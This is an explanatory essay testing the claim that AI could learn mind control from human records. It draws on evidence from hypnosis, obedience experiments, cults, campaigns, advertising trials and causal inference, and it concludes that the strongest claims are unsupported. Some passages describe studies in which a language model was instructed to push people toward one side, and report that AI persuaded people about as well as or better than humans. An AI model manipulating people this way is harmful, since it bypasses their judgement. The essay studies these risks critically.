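# Could AI Learn Mind Control from Observing People? The Claim and the Evidence

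## What is claimed, and what would count as mind control?

Many AI systems learn from records of what people have written, clicked, bought or watched. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text, and a video site's recommendation software learns from viewing histories. Some writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI, argue that such systems could learn much more than their builders intend. Human records contain many cases of one person influencing another, and a system that absorbed enough of them might learn to influence people more strongly than any human can, perhaps to the point of overriding their will. Believers and sceptics often argue about different things, partly because "mind control" can mean anything from a slanted news feed to a sound that makes a listener's arm move.

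### The claim in its strongest form

The boldest published version of the claim appeared in late 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many AI safety researchers read. In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), a writer posting as Trevor argued that anyone with enough behavioural data could build powerful manipulation systems from ten-year-old technology, and that large technology companies and intelligence agencies had probably done so already.

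The argument is that evolution produced the human brain without a plan, and the brain now operates far outside the environment that shaped it, so it probably has flaws that an outsider can exploit, as messy software does. Academic psychologists found few of these flaws because their studies were small and they had to think up each hypothesis themselves. Social media removes both limits. Billions of people scroll through feeds that a company controls, and their devices can record how long they pause on a post, how their eyes move and how their faces twitch. A difference of a few milliseconds means nothing in one person, but Trevor argued that over billions of hours such differences form correlations that a machine can use.

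The search uses a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit" (Krakovsky, 2021, *"Greedy" Is Good*). An ordinary randomised trial often assigns many of its subjects to treatments that turn out to do little, and the researcher learns this only at the end. *Machine learning methods re-engineer how we design*, a methods chapter, explains that a bandit keeps changing the odds of each treatment as results come in. Given ten versions of a post, it might show each to a thousand users, measure which versions bring people back the next day, and send most later users to the best two. It needs no theory of why they work. Trevor expects that years of this will turn up techniques no psychologist would have thought of, and that an attacker can test them on people who resemble the target and hardly needs to study the target.

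Trevor's one worked example is the "clown attack". People avoid ideas they associate with low-status advocates, so an attacker who wants to suppress an idea can make its least respectable supporters the most visible ones. The post's examples of such ideas are the hypothesis that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory and Edward Snowden's revelations about American mass surveillance.

### What Trevor argues and what Trevor only asserts

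There are good arguments for some of this. Platforms hold data on a scale that academic psychology never had, they can vary what each user sees, and trial and error works without a theory. Governments have obvious reasons to want the results.

The claim that anybody has found strong techniques this way is less well supported. Trevor was more than 90% confident that the brain is highly vulnerable to clown attacks, and more than 70% confident that governments or intelligence agencies deliberately use them, but offered no measurement of how much a clown attack influences anyone. Elsewhere Trevor wrote that the effectiveness of manipulation was growing tenfold every four years, again with no measurement. A reader undermined one of the two examples by pointing out in the comments that the Guardian, the New York Times and others had covered Snowden favourably, and Trevor apologised for implying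 otherwise. Another reader thought it about 70% likely that someone had carried out a clown attack on purpose, but saw no evidence that the practice was widespread.

Trevor presents the clown attack as proof that automated search can find flaws in human minds, but Trevor came up with it by thinking, without any such search. As a critic in the comments pointed out, people have always been able to put an unwelcome idea into the mouth of a low-status person. The example gives some support to the idea that status affects what people will consider, but none to the idea that machines have discovered flaws in human minds.

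A companion post, *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* (2023), gives scenarios that Trevor labels hypothetical. In one, Western agencies adjust the feeds of antiwar bloggers until the bloggers' facial expressions resemble those of people with severe depression. Trevor gave 95% odds that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies had used such methods to influence opinion about Covid or the war in Ukraine. To Trevor's credit, the post also says that a finding of only crude censorship would refute the model.

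But it is hard to see who could make that finding. When a reader objected that targeted advertising still works badly, Trevor answered that platforms might be showing random adverts on purpose, because uncannily accurate ones had frightened users away. If so, good and bad targeting both fit the theory. Even according to the original post, the world would look much as it does now whether mind-steering technology had won or did not exist. That leaves little support for Trevor's insistence that the burden of proof lies with the sceptics.

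Trevor also took back some of the strongest wording, changing "mathematically provable" to "a statistical induction". "Zero days", the security term for software flaws unknown to their maker, was a poor fit for effects that Trevor agreed were "very squishy and unreliable". The remaining claim is that a platform with enough data can push people in directions it can measure. One sympathetic commenter read the posts in roughly this way, as a claim about slow, diffuse influence on whole populations. The commenter saw a separate speculation that AI might intensify this influence into brainwashing as most people imagine it, which evidence for the diffuse influence does not support.

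The brainwashing picture comes from science fiction and is much older than the posts. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers activate a malignant superintelligence that may have killed or "rewritten" them before anyone understood what it was. In Charles Stross's story "Antibodies" (2000), a newborn AI plays psychedelic videos to its captives to overload their brains, the way a hacker overflows a computer's memory. Characters in Vinge's later novel *Rainbows End* (2006) have an acronym for irresistible persuasion, YGBM, or "You-Gotta-Believe-Me". Trevor's "zero days" repeat Stross's comparison between a brain and a hackable computer.

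### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion, mind control

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. A friend who shows you that the train is faster than the car, so that you take the train, has persuaded you. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) report in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that some scholars count force and threats as persuasion, while others count only reasoned argument. Their own definition excludes force but includes manipulation, which suits chatbots well because a chatbot can argue and trick in the same reply.

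Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours. A grandmother manipulates her grandson if she sighs about another Sunday alone so that he will visit. Real cases usually mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body.

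Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, as when a house seller invents a rival buyer. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents affect one another, points out that a deceiver needs the skills to identify what the target cannot check and then keep the false story consistent.

Coercion changes a person's options rather than their beliefs. A manager who says "work on Sunday or lose your job" doesn't need to trick the employee, who can reason perfectly well and still conclude that giving in is better than being fired. The line between coercion and manipulation is not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a threat to withdraw friendship, commonly called emotional blackmail, as manipulation.

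Mind control is influence that makes people act or believe as the influencer chooses, largely regardless of their own wishes and judgement. Everyday life has no clear case of it. The closest example is the popular image of a stage hypnotist who makes a volunteer cluck like a hen, if one takes the act at face value. Manipulation depends more on the target. A guilt trip fails on a grandson who feels no guilt, whereas mind control would have to work about as well on the reluctant as on the willing. A news feed that shifted one voter in fifty could decide an election, but that would not be mind control.

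None of this requires the AI to have a plan. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leave out intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether the company's language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that it was sentient, which nobody at Google had wanted.

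### Five levels of persuasive power

"More persuasive than a human" is too vague to test. A contributor to LessWrong has proposed a scale that is easier to argue about:

1. Subhuman. The system persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman, though it may convince you of a well-supported fact that it explains.
2. Ordinary human. It does about as well as someone in your life who really wants something, or the best car salesman at the local dealership.
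3. Charismatic leader. It matches the most persuasive people in history (the post names Steve Jobs, Hitler and Rasputin) and can give people new goals, such as devoting their lives to a cause.
4. Hypnotic. Its effect is much stronger than that of the most persuasive humans, but still has limits. One version addresses a vast number of people with a leader's skill and fits the message to each. The other gets individuals to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible.
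5. Arbitrary behavioural control. It can make you do anything your body is capable of. It plays a noise and your arm moves an inch to the left.

Superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most skilled humans, begins at level 4. Mind control begins later in level 4, with the version that gets people to act out of character, and is complete at level 5. Trevor's posts mostly describe the mass, personalised version of level 4 in the vocabulary of level 5. A weakness of the scale is that it doesn't separate how hard a system pushes each person from how many people it reaches. A level 2 system talking with a hundred million people could change a country more than a level 3 orator in a hall. The scale's creator would be surprised by anything beyond personalised mass charisma, but other writers dispute that view.

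### Four links

A machine could learn mind control by watching people only if the data contain the knowledge, training extracts it, somebody can make the resulting model act on it, and people respond strongly enough. All four conditions can hold at one level of the scale while one or more fail at the next.

AI systems learn mostly from observational data, such as forum arguments, shopping histories and video, which record what people did when nobody was assigning the conditions at random. These records are enormous but can reveal little about a person. One of Trevor's critics remarked that YouTube, after years of tracking its user, had not worked out that the user was not a Christian. The most extreme forms of control pose a further difficulty, because records of ordinary life show ordinary influence. If nobody has ever made a stranger's arm move with a noise, no recording shows how to do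 it, and a system could learn how only by extrapolating or by running its own experiments. A bandit algorithm does run experiments, so it learns from more than observation.

Training turns records into a predictive model, a system that guesses the next or missing part of its data. To train a language model, a program hides the next word of a text, has the model guess it, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely, and repeats this an immense number of times. Picking up something about why people give in helps a model guess how a quarrel or a sales call ends. How much a model picks up is an empirical question. The same critic doubted that there is much to find, arguing that the brain is a chaotic system and that subliminal cues fail to steer people reliably even in a laboratory. Trevor replied that a bandit can tolerate a high failure rate because it gets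 so many tries.

The model then has to act on its predictions. A program that predicts umbrella sales from the weather forecast has not learned how to sell umbrellas. Much of the technical dispute is about the step from predicting people to steering them.

The last part of the claim concerns the human response. Another of Trevor's critics wrote that a flaw in an operating system can give an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a "flaw" such as the taste for junk food might make a person eat 5% more calories a day. (The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement.) Someone answered that religions, parties and nations already direct most people's lives without a secret back door. Both points seem partly right, but churches and nations influence people over years, through families and laws, and a message on a screen can do far less.

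### How researchers measure influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic design as most persuasion experiments. It reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five exchanges with the model, which was instructed to push one side. A control group instead read static information cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave a final position and, as tests of behaviour, was asked to make a commitment in principle and a commitment of money.

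The control group matters because people change their answers for many reasons, including having thought about the question for ten minutes. Krakovsky calls randomised trials the gold standard for establishing causes because, with enough participants, random assignment evens out the other differences between the groups, and the remaining difference comes from the treatment. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot move on average from 50 to 58, and people who read cards move from 50 to 53. The chatbot's effect is then 5 percentage points, the difference between the two shifts.

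An average shift of 5 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 50 points, and only the second would be alarming. The comparison also matters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes an experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a professional canvasser. The AI system raised 10.8 percentage points more of the bonus, or about 11 pence per participant. This measures donations rather than agreement, and it compares two persuaders, so it does not show how much either raised compared with no persuasion. The usual measure also does not distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive efficacy" because a shift in belief may come from good arguments, manipulative ones or both. A shift may not last, either. Burtell and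 Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland's work of the 1950s, warn that people can seem persuaded and then behave exactly as before.

On this kind of scale, mind control would move most people, including those who began firmly opposed, close to whatever number the influencer had chosen, rather than shifting them by a few points, and they would act on it afterwards. Researchers can look for that on harmless questions. They cannot ethically try to make volunteers seriously harm themselves, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge of their own studies, so controlled experiments will never directly test the most frightening versions of the claim.

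## What can hypnosis, coercion and mass campaigns do to people?

How much an AI could learn from records of human influence depends first on how strong that influence has been. Hypnotists, interrogators, religious recruiters and election campaigns have all tried hard to change what people do, and there are data on the results for most of them.

The popular idea of mind control comes largely from hypnosis. A hypnotist usually begins with an induction, a few minutes of talk that invites the listener to relax and focus on the hypnotist's voice. The hypnotist then makes suggestions, for example that the listener's arm has become too stiff to bend. People who respond well report that the arm stiffened by itself.

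### Who responds to a hypnotist

Researchers most often measure how responsive people are to hypnosis with the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, a test that takes about an hour and is often played from a tape. After the hypnotic induction, listeners hear twelve suggestions, for instance that their head is falling forward, that their fingers are locked together or that a fly is buzzing nearby. They then score themselves on how many suggestions worked.

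Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, pooled 15 studies in which 1,963 people took the full scale, and counted eleven of its twelve tasks. About 31% of people passed eight or more, 57% four to seven, and 12% three or fewer. Most were students, and the share of high scorers ranged from 17% to 48% across studies. Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion*, give the conventional figure of 15–20% high scorers, so who counts as "highly suggestible" depends a good deal on who takes the test and what cutoff researchers use. Surgical patients and other people with no special interest in hypnosis seem to respond less. When 428 of them took a short version with five tasks, 37% responded to none, compared with 13% for the same five tasks in the mostly student samples. Nobody has given both versions to the same people, so the test itself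 may account for some of the gap.

In one survey, 79% of students thought that success depends on the hypnotist's skill. Lynn and colleagues call this pure myth. Inexperienced experimenters got normal scores from their subjects, and reviewers have found no good evidence that one induction works better than another. So an AI that talked better than every human hypnotist might have very little room to improve on their results.

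Training or tricking the listener can raise hypnotic suggestibility scores. Between 25% and 50% of low scorers who completed one training programme later tested as high, but the programme requires a willing trainee. David Wilson secretly gave a room a faint red tinge while suggesting to people that it was turning red, and they later scored much higher than a comparison group. In a 1989 replication, 73% of participants scored high and none scored low, but another team failed to reproduce the effect.

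### What hypnotised people will do

Hypnosis has real effects on people who want them. Lynn and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the average client who received hypnosis as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment, improved more than at least 70% of clients who received the therapy alone. Hypnosis also changes how actions feel. In *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements*, a small brain-imaging experiment, hypnotised people rated their control over a deliberate hand movement at 9.2 out of 10. After suggestions that made the movement feel involuntary, they rated it at 4.0.

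That looks a little like the top of the five-level scale, where a noise makes your arm move. But the listener can usually refuse. When experimenters told people that they could become deeply immersed in suggestions and still resist them, they did not respond to 95% of the suggestions. The induction also adds little. When hypnotised people do respond more than people who hear the same suggestions wide awake, they typically respond to only one and a half to two more suggestions out of twelve.

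Older experiments on whether people can resist hypnotic suggestions contradict one another. *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* (Orne, 1972) describes a 1920s experiment in which P. C. Young asked people to choose one suggestion in advance and resist it, which they did. W. R. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and got the opposite result. Another researcher reported that one woman could not resist even for money. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who spent much of his career on this question, thought the participants were picking up what each experimenter expected of them. He also complained that both sides could explain away any contrary result. If a hypnotised person refused, believers said the trance was too shallow, and if the person obeyed, sceptics said they had secretly wanted to.

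### Snakes and acid

Two early studies seemed to show that hypnosis could compel people to do dangerous things. Hypnotised people reached for venomous snakes and threw acid at an assistant, while people who were awake held back. In 1960 Orne and Frederick Evans repeated the procedure at the University of Sydney and published the results in *Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965).

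The experimenters gave each participant three tasks: to pick up a red-bellied black snake, to take a dissolving coin out of concentrated nitric acid with bare fingers, and to throw the acid in the assistant's face. They silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of the snake and swapped the acid for coloured liquid before the throw. The coin task used real acid, with a basin of soapy water close by.

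The experiment improved on the earlier ones mainly through its comparison groups. Six people who had failed to respond to hypnosis pretended to be hypnotised. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending, so he could not unknowingly press the truly hypnotised people harder. Other participants stayed awake and did not pretend to be hypnotised.

| Group of six | What the experimenter's manner conveyed | What they did |
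|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | He expected them to obey | Five did everything; the sixth became upset at a harmless lizard and stopped |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | He expected them to obey | All six attempted everything |
| Awake, told they were a comparison group | He expected them to obey | Five did both acid tasks, but two of these refused the snake |
| Awake, treated as in the earliest study | He expected them to refuse | Three reached for the snake; one did the acid tasks |

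The next day the experimenters asked the five hypnotised people who had obeyed, now awake and with no memory of the session, whether they would do it again. Most refused, as in the earlier work. From that comparison alone, a researcher would have concluded that hypnosis made the difference. University colleagues whom Orne and Evans approached informally refused even to take out the coin.

Participants said afterwards that they had felt safe because responsible scientists were in charge. Some assumed that somebody had removed the snake's venom, and one thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. Orne and Evans therefore drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis can force anyone to do harm. They doubted that a laboratory could ever answer the question, because participants assume that nobody will get hurt. The experiment had six people per group, too few to detect a modest extra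 effect of hypnosis.

There is fairly strong evidence that a stranger with the right job title can get most of a group of students to put their hands in acid within a single session. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Orne discusses, gave similar results. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks, which were fake, and between 30% and 66% went to the top of the scale while the victim begged them to stop. Forty psychiatrists had guessed that about one person in a thousand would. These results support claims of powerful AI persuasion better than hypnosis does. The influence came from trust in an institution, though, and Orne thought that most participants had judged correctly that nobody would get hurt. He accepted that a crook could pose as a scientist and exploit that trust, but regarded this as ordinary trickery.

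Reports from outside the laboratory are more disturbing and harder to interpret. Orne recounts a case from the psychologist Milton Kline in which a physician, angry that a hypnotised patient kept eating between meals, suggested that if she did it again she would kill her pet dog. She did eat between meals again, and she killed the dog. Kline also arranged for hypnotists to try to make a lawyer expose himself in what seemed to be a public place, and only some of them succeeded. Orne reviewed the legal cases and found none in which hypnosis had led to antisocial or destructive acts without a long, intense relationship that could explain the acts by itself. He held that nobody can hypnotise a stranger against their wishes or without their knowledge.

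### Is hypnosis a special state?

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what happens in hypnosis, and the answer bears on whether a machine could impose it.

No one has found a reliable physical marker of a hypnotic trance, and people respond to much the same suggestions without a hypnotic induction. Both findings count against the traditional view that the induction puts people into an altered state of consciousness in which suggestions bypass ordinary judgement. If that view were right, someone might find a better way to trigger the state. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* reports that many researchers have dropped the question of whether hypnosis is an altered state as unhelpful, though it defends "altered state" as a loose label for experiences that tend to occur together.

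Lynn and colleagues give most of the credit to expectation, motivation and a person's general readiness to respond to suggestion. Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues (2025), in *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?*, designed a neat test of the part that expectation plays. Each volunteer heard four six-minute recordings. Two were conventional inductions and two were fakes, one of them white noise. The software then described one real and one fake recording as proven hypnosis, and the other two as control procedures that could not hypnotise anyone. *Gamma power and beta envelope correlation are potential neural predictors*, an analysis of an experiment with this design, gives the sizes of the effects. Describing a real induction as a control lowered the depth of hypnosis that people reported by 2.46 points, whereas a fake described as hypnosis came out only 0.81 points below a real one. The label did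 about three times as much as the content. (Both figures rest on people's own ratings, which a wish to please the experimenters could inflate.)

A third account, cold control theory, comes from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* gives the example of hearing a buzzing mosquito that isn't there. You form the intention to imagine the mosquito but lose track of having formed it, so the buzzing seems to come from outside. On this theory, the hypnotised person produces the whole effect. In *Entranced*, a 2026 magazine article, Musser reports Dienes's story of telling a highly responsive woman that she could turn a green bottle red. She began to say that she couldn't, and then saw it turn red. Musser tried a series of similar suggestions with Dienes and felt almost nothing.

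On both the expectation and cold control accounts, an outside influencer depends on the listener's cooperation. A deceiver can still trick people by creating false expectations, as happened with the tinted room, but neither account gives any reason to think there is a hidden command channel for an AI to discover.

### Hypnosis by recording or chatbot

Hypnosis can work without a hypnotist in the room. The Harvard scale is given on tape, and Lynn and colleagues describe experiments in which a hidden camera filmed people listening to taped suggestions. Those who responded to hypnosis kept responding when they believed they were alone, whereas people who were faking responded less and did more unrelated things. This is good evidence that people don't respond just out of politeness to the experimenter.

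Medical staff use recordings too. In *Audio-guided self-hypnosis for reduction of claustrophobia during MR imaging*, patients waiting for a scan listened to a 23-minute recording that they could switch off at any time. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the study is weak evidence that the recording itself helped. *Hypnosis*, an article on managing cancer pain, mentions some evidence that recordings work less well than an in-person hypnotist.

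None of these studies used a chatbot as the hypnotist. A chatbot might close some of the gap between a tape and a human hypnotist because it could answer the listener. None of the studies tested people who did not want to take part, and there appears to be no controlled study in which a recording or a chatbot tried to hypnotise such people.

### Drugs, prison camps and cults

In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency set up MKUltra, a secret programme of research on controlling behaviour through drugs, hypnosis and other means. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that CIA officers had given LSD to people without their knowledge. One of those people, the Army scientist Frank Olson, fell to his death days later. In 1977 the agency's director told the Senate that surviving records described 149 sub-projects, eight of which concerned hypnosis.

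Neither inquiry found a working method of mind control. The evidence is incomplete because Richard Helms, an earlier director, had ordered staff to destroy the programme's files in 1973. The historian Rebecca Lemov told Musser that nobody can therefore be sure what the agency concluded about hypnosis. According to Musser, many scholars think the agency gave up on hypnotised assassins because hypnosis was too unreliable. The Human Ecology Fund, a CIA front, helped to pay for Orne's snake and acid experiment, but the results did not support the idea that hypnosis could create an assassin.

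American fears of "brainwashing" came largely from the Korean War, in which Chinese captors got many American prisoners to sign petitions and confess to invented crimes. The captors used hunger, isolation, group criticism and repeatedly rewritten confessions, not any exotic technique. When the war ended, 21 of the more than 4,000 surviving American prisoners refused to go home, and most of the 21 later returned. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had gone through "thought reform" in China. He found that most of the Westerners had given up the imposed beliefs after their release. Total control over a person's food, sleep and company could make most people comply, but it seldom changed their beliefs permanently.

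Cults recruit people without imprisoning them, at least at first. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church, the "Moonies", in and around London in 1979 (*The Making of a Moonie*, 1984). Around 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The attendees had already agreed to spend days with the group, so a random sample of Londoners would presumably have been even less likely to join.

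A group that converts few people can still have terrible power over those who stay. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, his settlement in the Guyanese jungle, most of them from poison he had told them to take. About a third were children, and armed guards stood by, so many of the deaths were not suicides. Still, some adults seem to have obeyed willingly, after years in the group and months cut off from everyone else.

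### Election campaigns and Cambridge Analytica

Mass campaigns reach millions of people, but only for a few minutes each. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and added nine of their own. The average effect on which candidate people preferred in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day did have an effect when it was measured immediately, but the effect faded. Contact also had an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters.

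Televised campaign advertisements only slightly change how people rate candidates. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people, and published the results in 2020. An advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or roughly one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

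It is easier to get people to act on a view they already hold. Before a 2006 primary in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an updated list after the election. Turnout was about 38% in those households and 30% in households that received no letter, a very large difference for this kind of research. The letter worked by threatening people with embarrassment, which makes it manipulation under the definition used so far, but it pushed them towards something most of them already thought they should do.

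Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, told clients that it could target voters by personality. In a serious breach of privacy, it obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. The company worked for Ted Cruz, who lost the 2016 Republican nomination, and then for Donald Trump, whose digital director later said that he had not used the personality profiles. Britain's data protection regulator seized the company's files and reported in 2020 that it had relied mostly on widely available methods, and that its own staff had doubted their accuracy. Nobody has published an experiment that compares voters it targeted with similar voters it left alone, so its effect is unknown. The results of other campaigns suggest that the effect was small, which makes the case very weak evidence of mind control.

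### How far up the scale people have got

Most professional persuasion reaches the second level of the scale, that of a good salesman, and campaign advertisements often fall short of it. A few leaders have reached the third level and given people new aims for life. The people they changed were a small, self-selected minority who stayed for months or years, and the leaders usually controlled whom their followers spent time with and their surroundings, as well as the message.

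Jim Jones got people to act far out of character, as at the fourth level, but he did it through the familiar means of isolation, fear, loyalty and guns. Hypnosis seems more mysterious, but effects as strong as the red bottle occur in only a small minority of people, who are all willing and can generally stop.

Nobody has demonstrated complete control, the fifth level, over anyone. Prison camps came closest to overriding unwilling people, and they needed guards and hunger. An AI that studied every record of human influence would find many cases of people patiently influencing willing subjects or using force on unwilling ones, but none of a stranger taking control of an unwilling person with words alone.

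## Does learning to predict people teach a system to steer them?

Human records are full of ordinary persuasion, which an AI system might learn even if the records contain no mind control. But it might learn only to predict people, not to steer them. For example, someone who sees an ambulance outside a house can predict that a person inside is probably ill, but sending the ambulance away would not cure that person.

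The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that separates these two kinds of knowledge. P(y | x) is the probability of y given x, meaning in the cases where x happened. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody makes x happen, regardless of what would normally cause it. The probability of illness in a house is high given that an ambulance has come. If somebody sends ambulances to houses picked at random, the probability of illness in those houses is just the usual rate for the town. Someone who wants to influence people needs to know P(y | do(x)), but records of ordinary life mostly supply P(y | x).

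### A charity misreads its own records

Suppose a charity keeps a log of 2,000 people, half of them sympathetic to its cause. Its volunteers send an emotional appeal mainly to people who seem likely to give, so 800 of the 1,000 sympathetic people get one, and 200 of the 1,000 unsympathetic people do. Suppose also that the appeal has no effect, so half of the sympathetic people and a tenth of the unsympathetic people donate whether or not they get it.

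| | Sympathetic | Unsympathetic | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the appeal | 400 of 800 donated (50%) | 20 of 200 donated (10%) | 420 of 1,000 donated (42%) |
| Did not get it | 100 of 200 donated (50%) | 80 of 800 donated (10%) | 180 of 1,000 donated (18%) |

If the charity sends the appeal to all 2,000 people, 500 sympathetic people and 100 unsympathetic ones will donate, which is 30%. It would also get 30% if it sent the appeal to nobody, so the appeal doesn't raise donations, even though it appears to more than double them in the right-hand column. In Pearl's notation, P(donate | appeal) is 0.42 and P(donate | do(appeal)) is 0.30.

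Sympathy is the confounder, a factor that affects both who gets the appeal and who donates. Getting the appeal is a sign of sympathy, just as the ambulance is a sign of illness.

A predictive model trained on this log would correctly forecast 42% for someone who got the appeal. Another million entries from the same log would only bring its forecast closer to 42%. The mistake is using the forecast to decide whether to send more appeals.

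If the charity has recorded who is sympathetic, it can repair the estimate. It works out the donation rate separately for sympathetic and unsympathetic people who got the appeal, and then weights each rate by that group's share of the whole population:

P(donate | do(appeal)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

The raw figure of 42% is an average of the same two donation rates with the wrong weights (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), because 80% of the people who got the appeal were sympathetic.

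This repair works only under certain conditions, which *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) sets out for advertising. The first, "unconfoundedness", means that once the analyst has accounted for the recorded facts, nothing else connects who received the influence with how they would have behaved anyway. The second, "overlap", means that people of every recorded kind sometimes receive the influence and sometimes don't. If the volunteers had written to every sympathetic person, there would be no record of what sympathetic people do without a letter. The third is that one person's letter must not affect another person's donation. An analyst can check the records for overlap, but no test on the records can establish unconfoundedness, because the problem comes from facts missing from them.

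A rough record of the confounder may not help much. Suppose the charity has to guess people's sympathy from their social media posts, and is right four times in five. After the same correction, the useless appeal still has an apparent effect of about 18 percentage points, compared with 24 in the raw log.

### How far wrong the estimates are

Facebook is a good place to measure how large such errors get, because it keeps very detailed records of its users and also runs randomised trials. In a trial, the company randomly divides an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who may see the advert, and a control group, who never do. Researchers can estimate the advert's effect from the test group's records alone, then compare that estimate with the trial's result.

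Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared statistical estimates of advertising's effect with trial results for 15 American campaigns. In the trial of one retailer's campaign, aimed at 25.5 million people, those who saw the advert were 73% more likely to buy than they would have been without it. Simply comparing people who saw the advert with people who didn't gave 316%. Correcting for age and gender brought this down to 222%. With the richest data on each user, the statistical methods gave answers between 37% and 100%, and the closest was 74%.

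The same methods and data failed badly on another campaign. The trial found a 2.4% increase in purchases, but the closest estimate from the records was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group had seen that advert, and the researchers suspect that Facebook's software had picked out the people most likely to buy. In a third campaign, the trial again found an increase of about 2%, while almost every method implied that the advert had put people off buying. Across the 15 campaigns, the estimated increase was wrong by a factor of three in half the cases. Without a trial to check against, an analyst could not have told which estimates were good.

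*Close Enough?* repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 facts about each user. One of its three authors works for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and few outsiders could get such data. The researchers tried matching, which compares people who saw the advert with people who had a similar estimated chance of seeing it. They also tried double machine learning, which trains one model to predict who will see the advert and another to predict who will buy, then tests whether people who saw it unexpectedly also bought unexpectedly often.

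| What the advert was meant to increase | Median increase in the trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an automatic auction each time it has space for an advert, and it doesn't keep all the details that decide who wins. A large part of the problem is that the software is good at finding likely customers. If it found them perfectly, the records would contain nobody comparable who hadn't seen the advert.

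Advertising may be an unusually hard case for this reason. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found that the statistical methods of the time could not reproduce the results of a randomised trial of job training. In 2015 Guido Imbens applied newer methods to the same data and came close to the trial's results. But people also choose their words based on things that are not recorded. A salesman changes his pitch when a customer frowns, and a transcript leaves out the frown. A system that learned from sales transcripts would have much the same trouble as Facebook's analysts.

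### What a stock of trials adds

A system can learn much more about steering people from interventional data, meaning records of experiments in which somebody chose who was exposed to the influence. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model to predict how well an advertising campaign works, using each past trial as one training example. The latest version, from 2026, used 2,226 trials on Meta's platforms. For campaigns the model had not seen, its predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in extra sales or sign-ups per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's usual measure, which credits the last advert a person clicked.

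Most of this success depended on having many trials. The figure was 37% with 50 trials, 72% with 400, and 81% with 1,600. The model also did less well on cases unlike those it was trained on. Its figure was 72% for advertisers that were not in its training data, and it fell by 25 percentage points for travel companies when the model had not trained on any. It fell by about 21 points when the model predicted across different years. Some of what works on people evidently changes from one setting or year to the next.

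*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes randomly withholding ads from part of every audience an advertiser targets. Routine marketing would then produce a constant supply of experiments, from which a model could learn to predict how ads affect individuals as well as the overall effect of a campaign.

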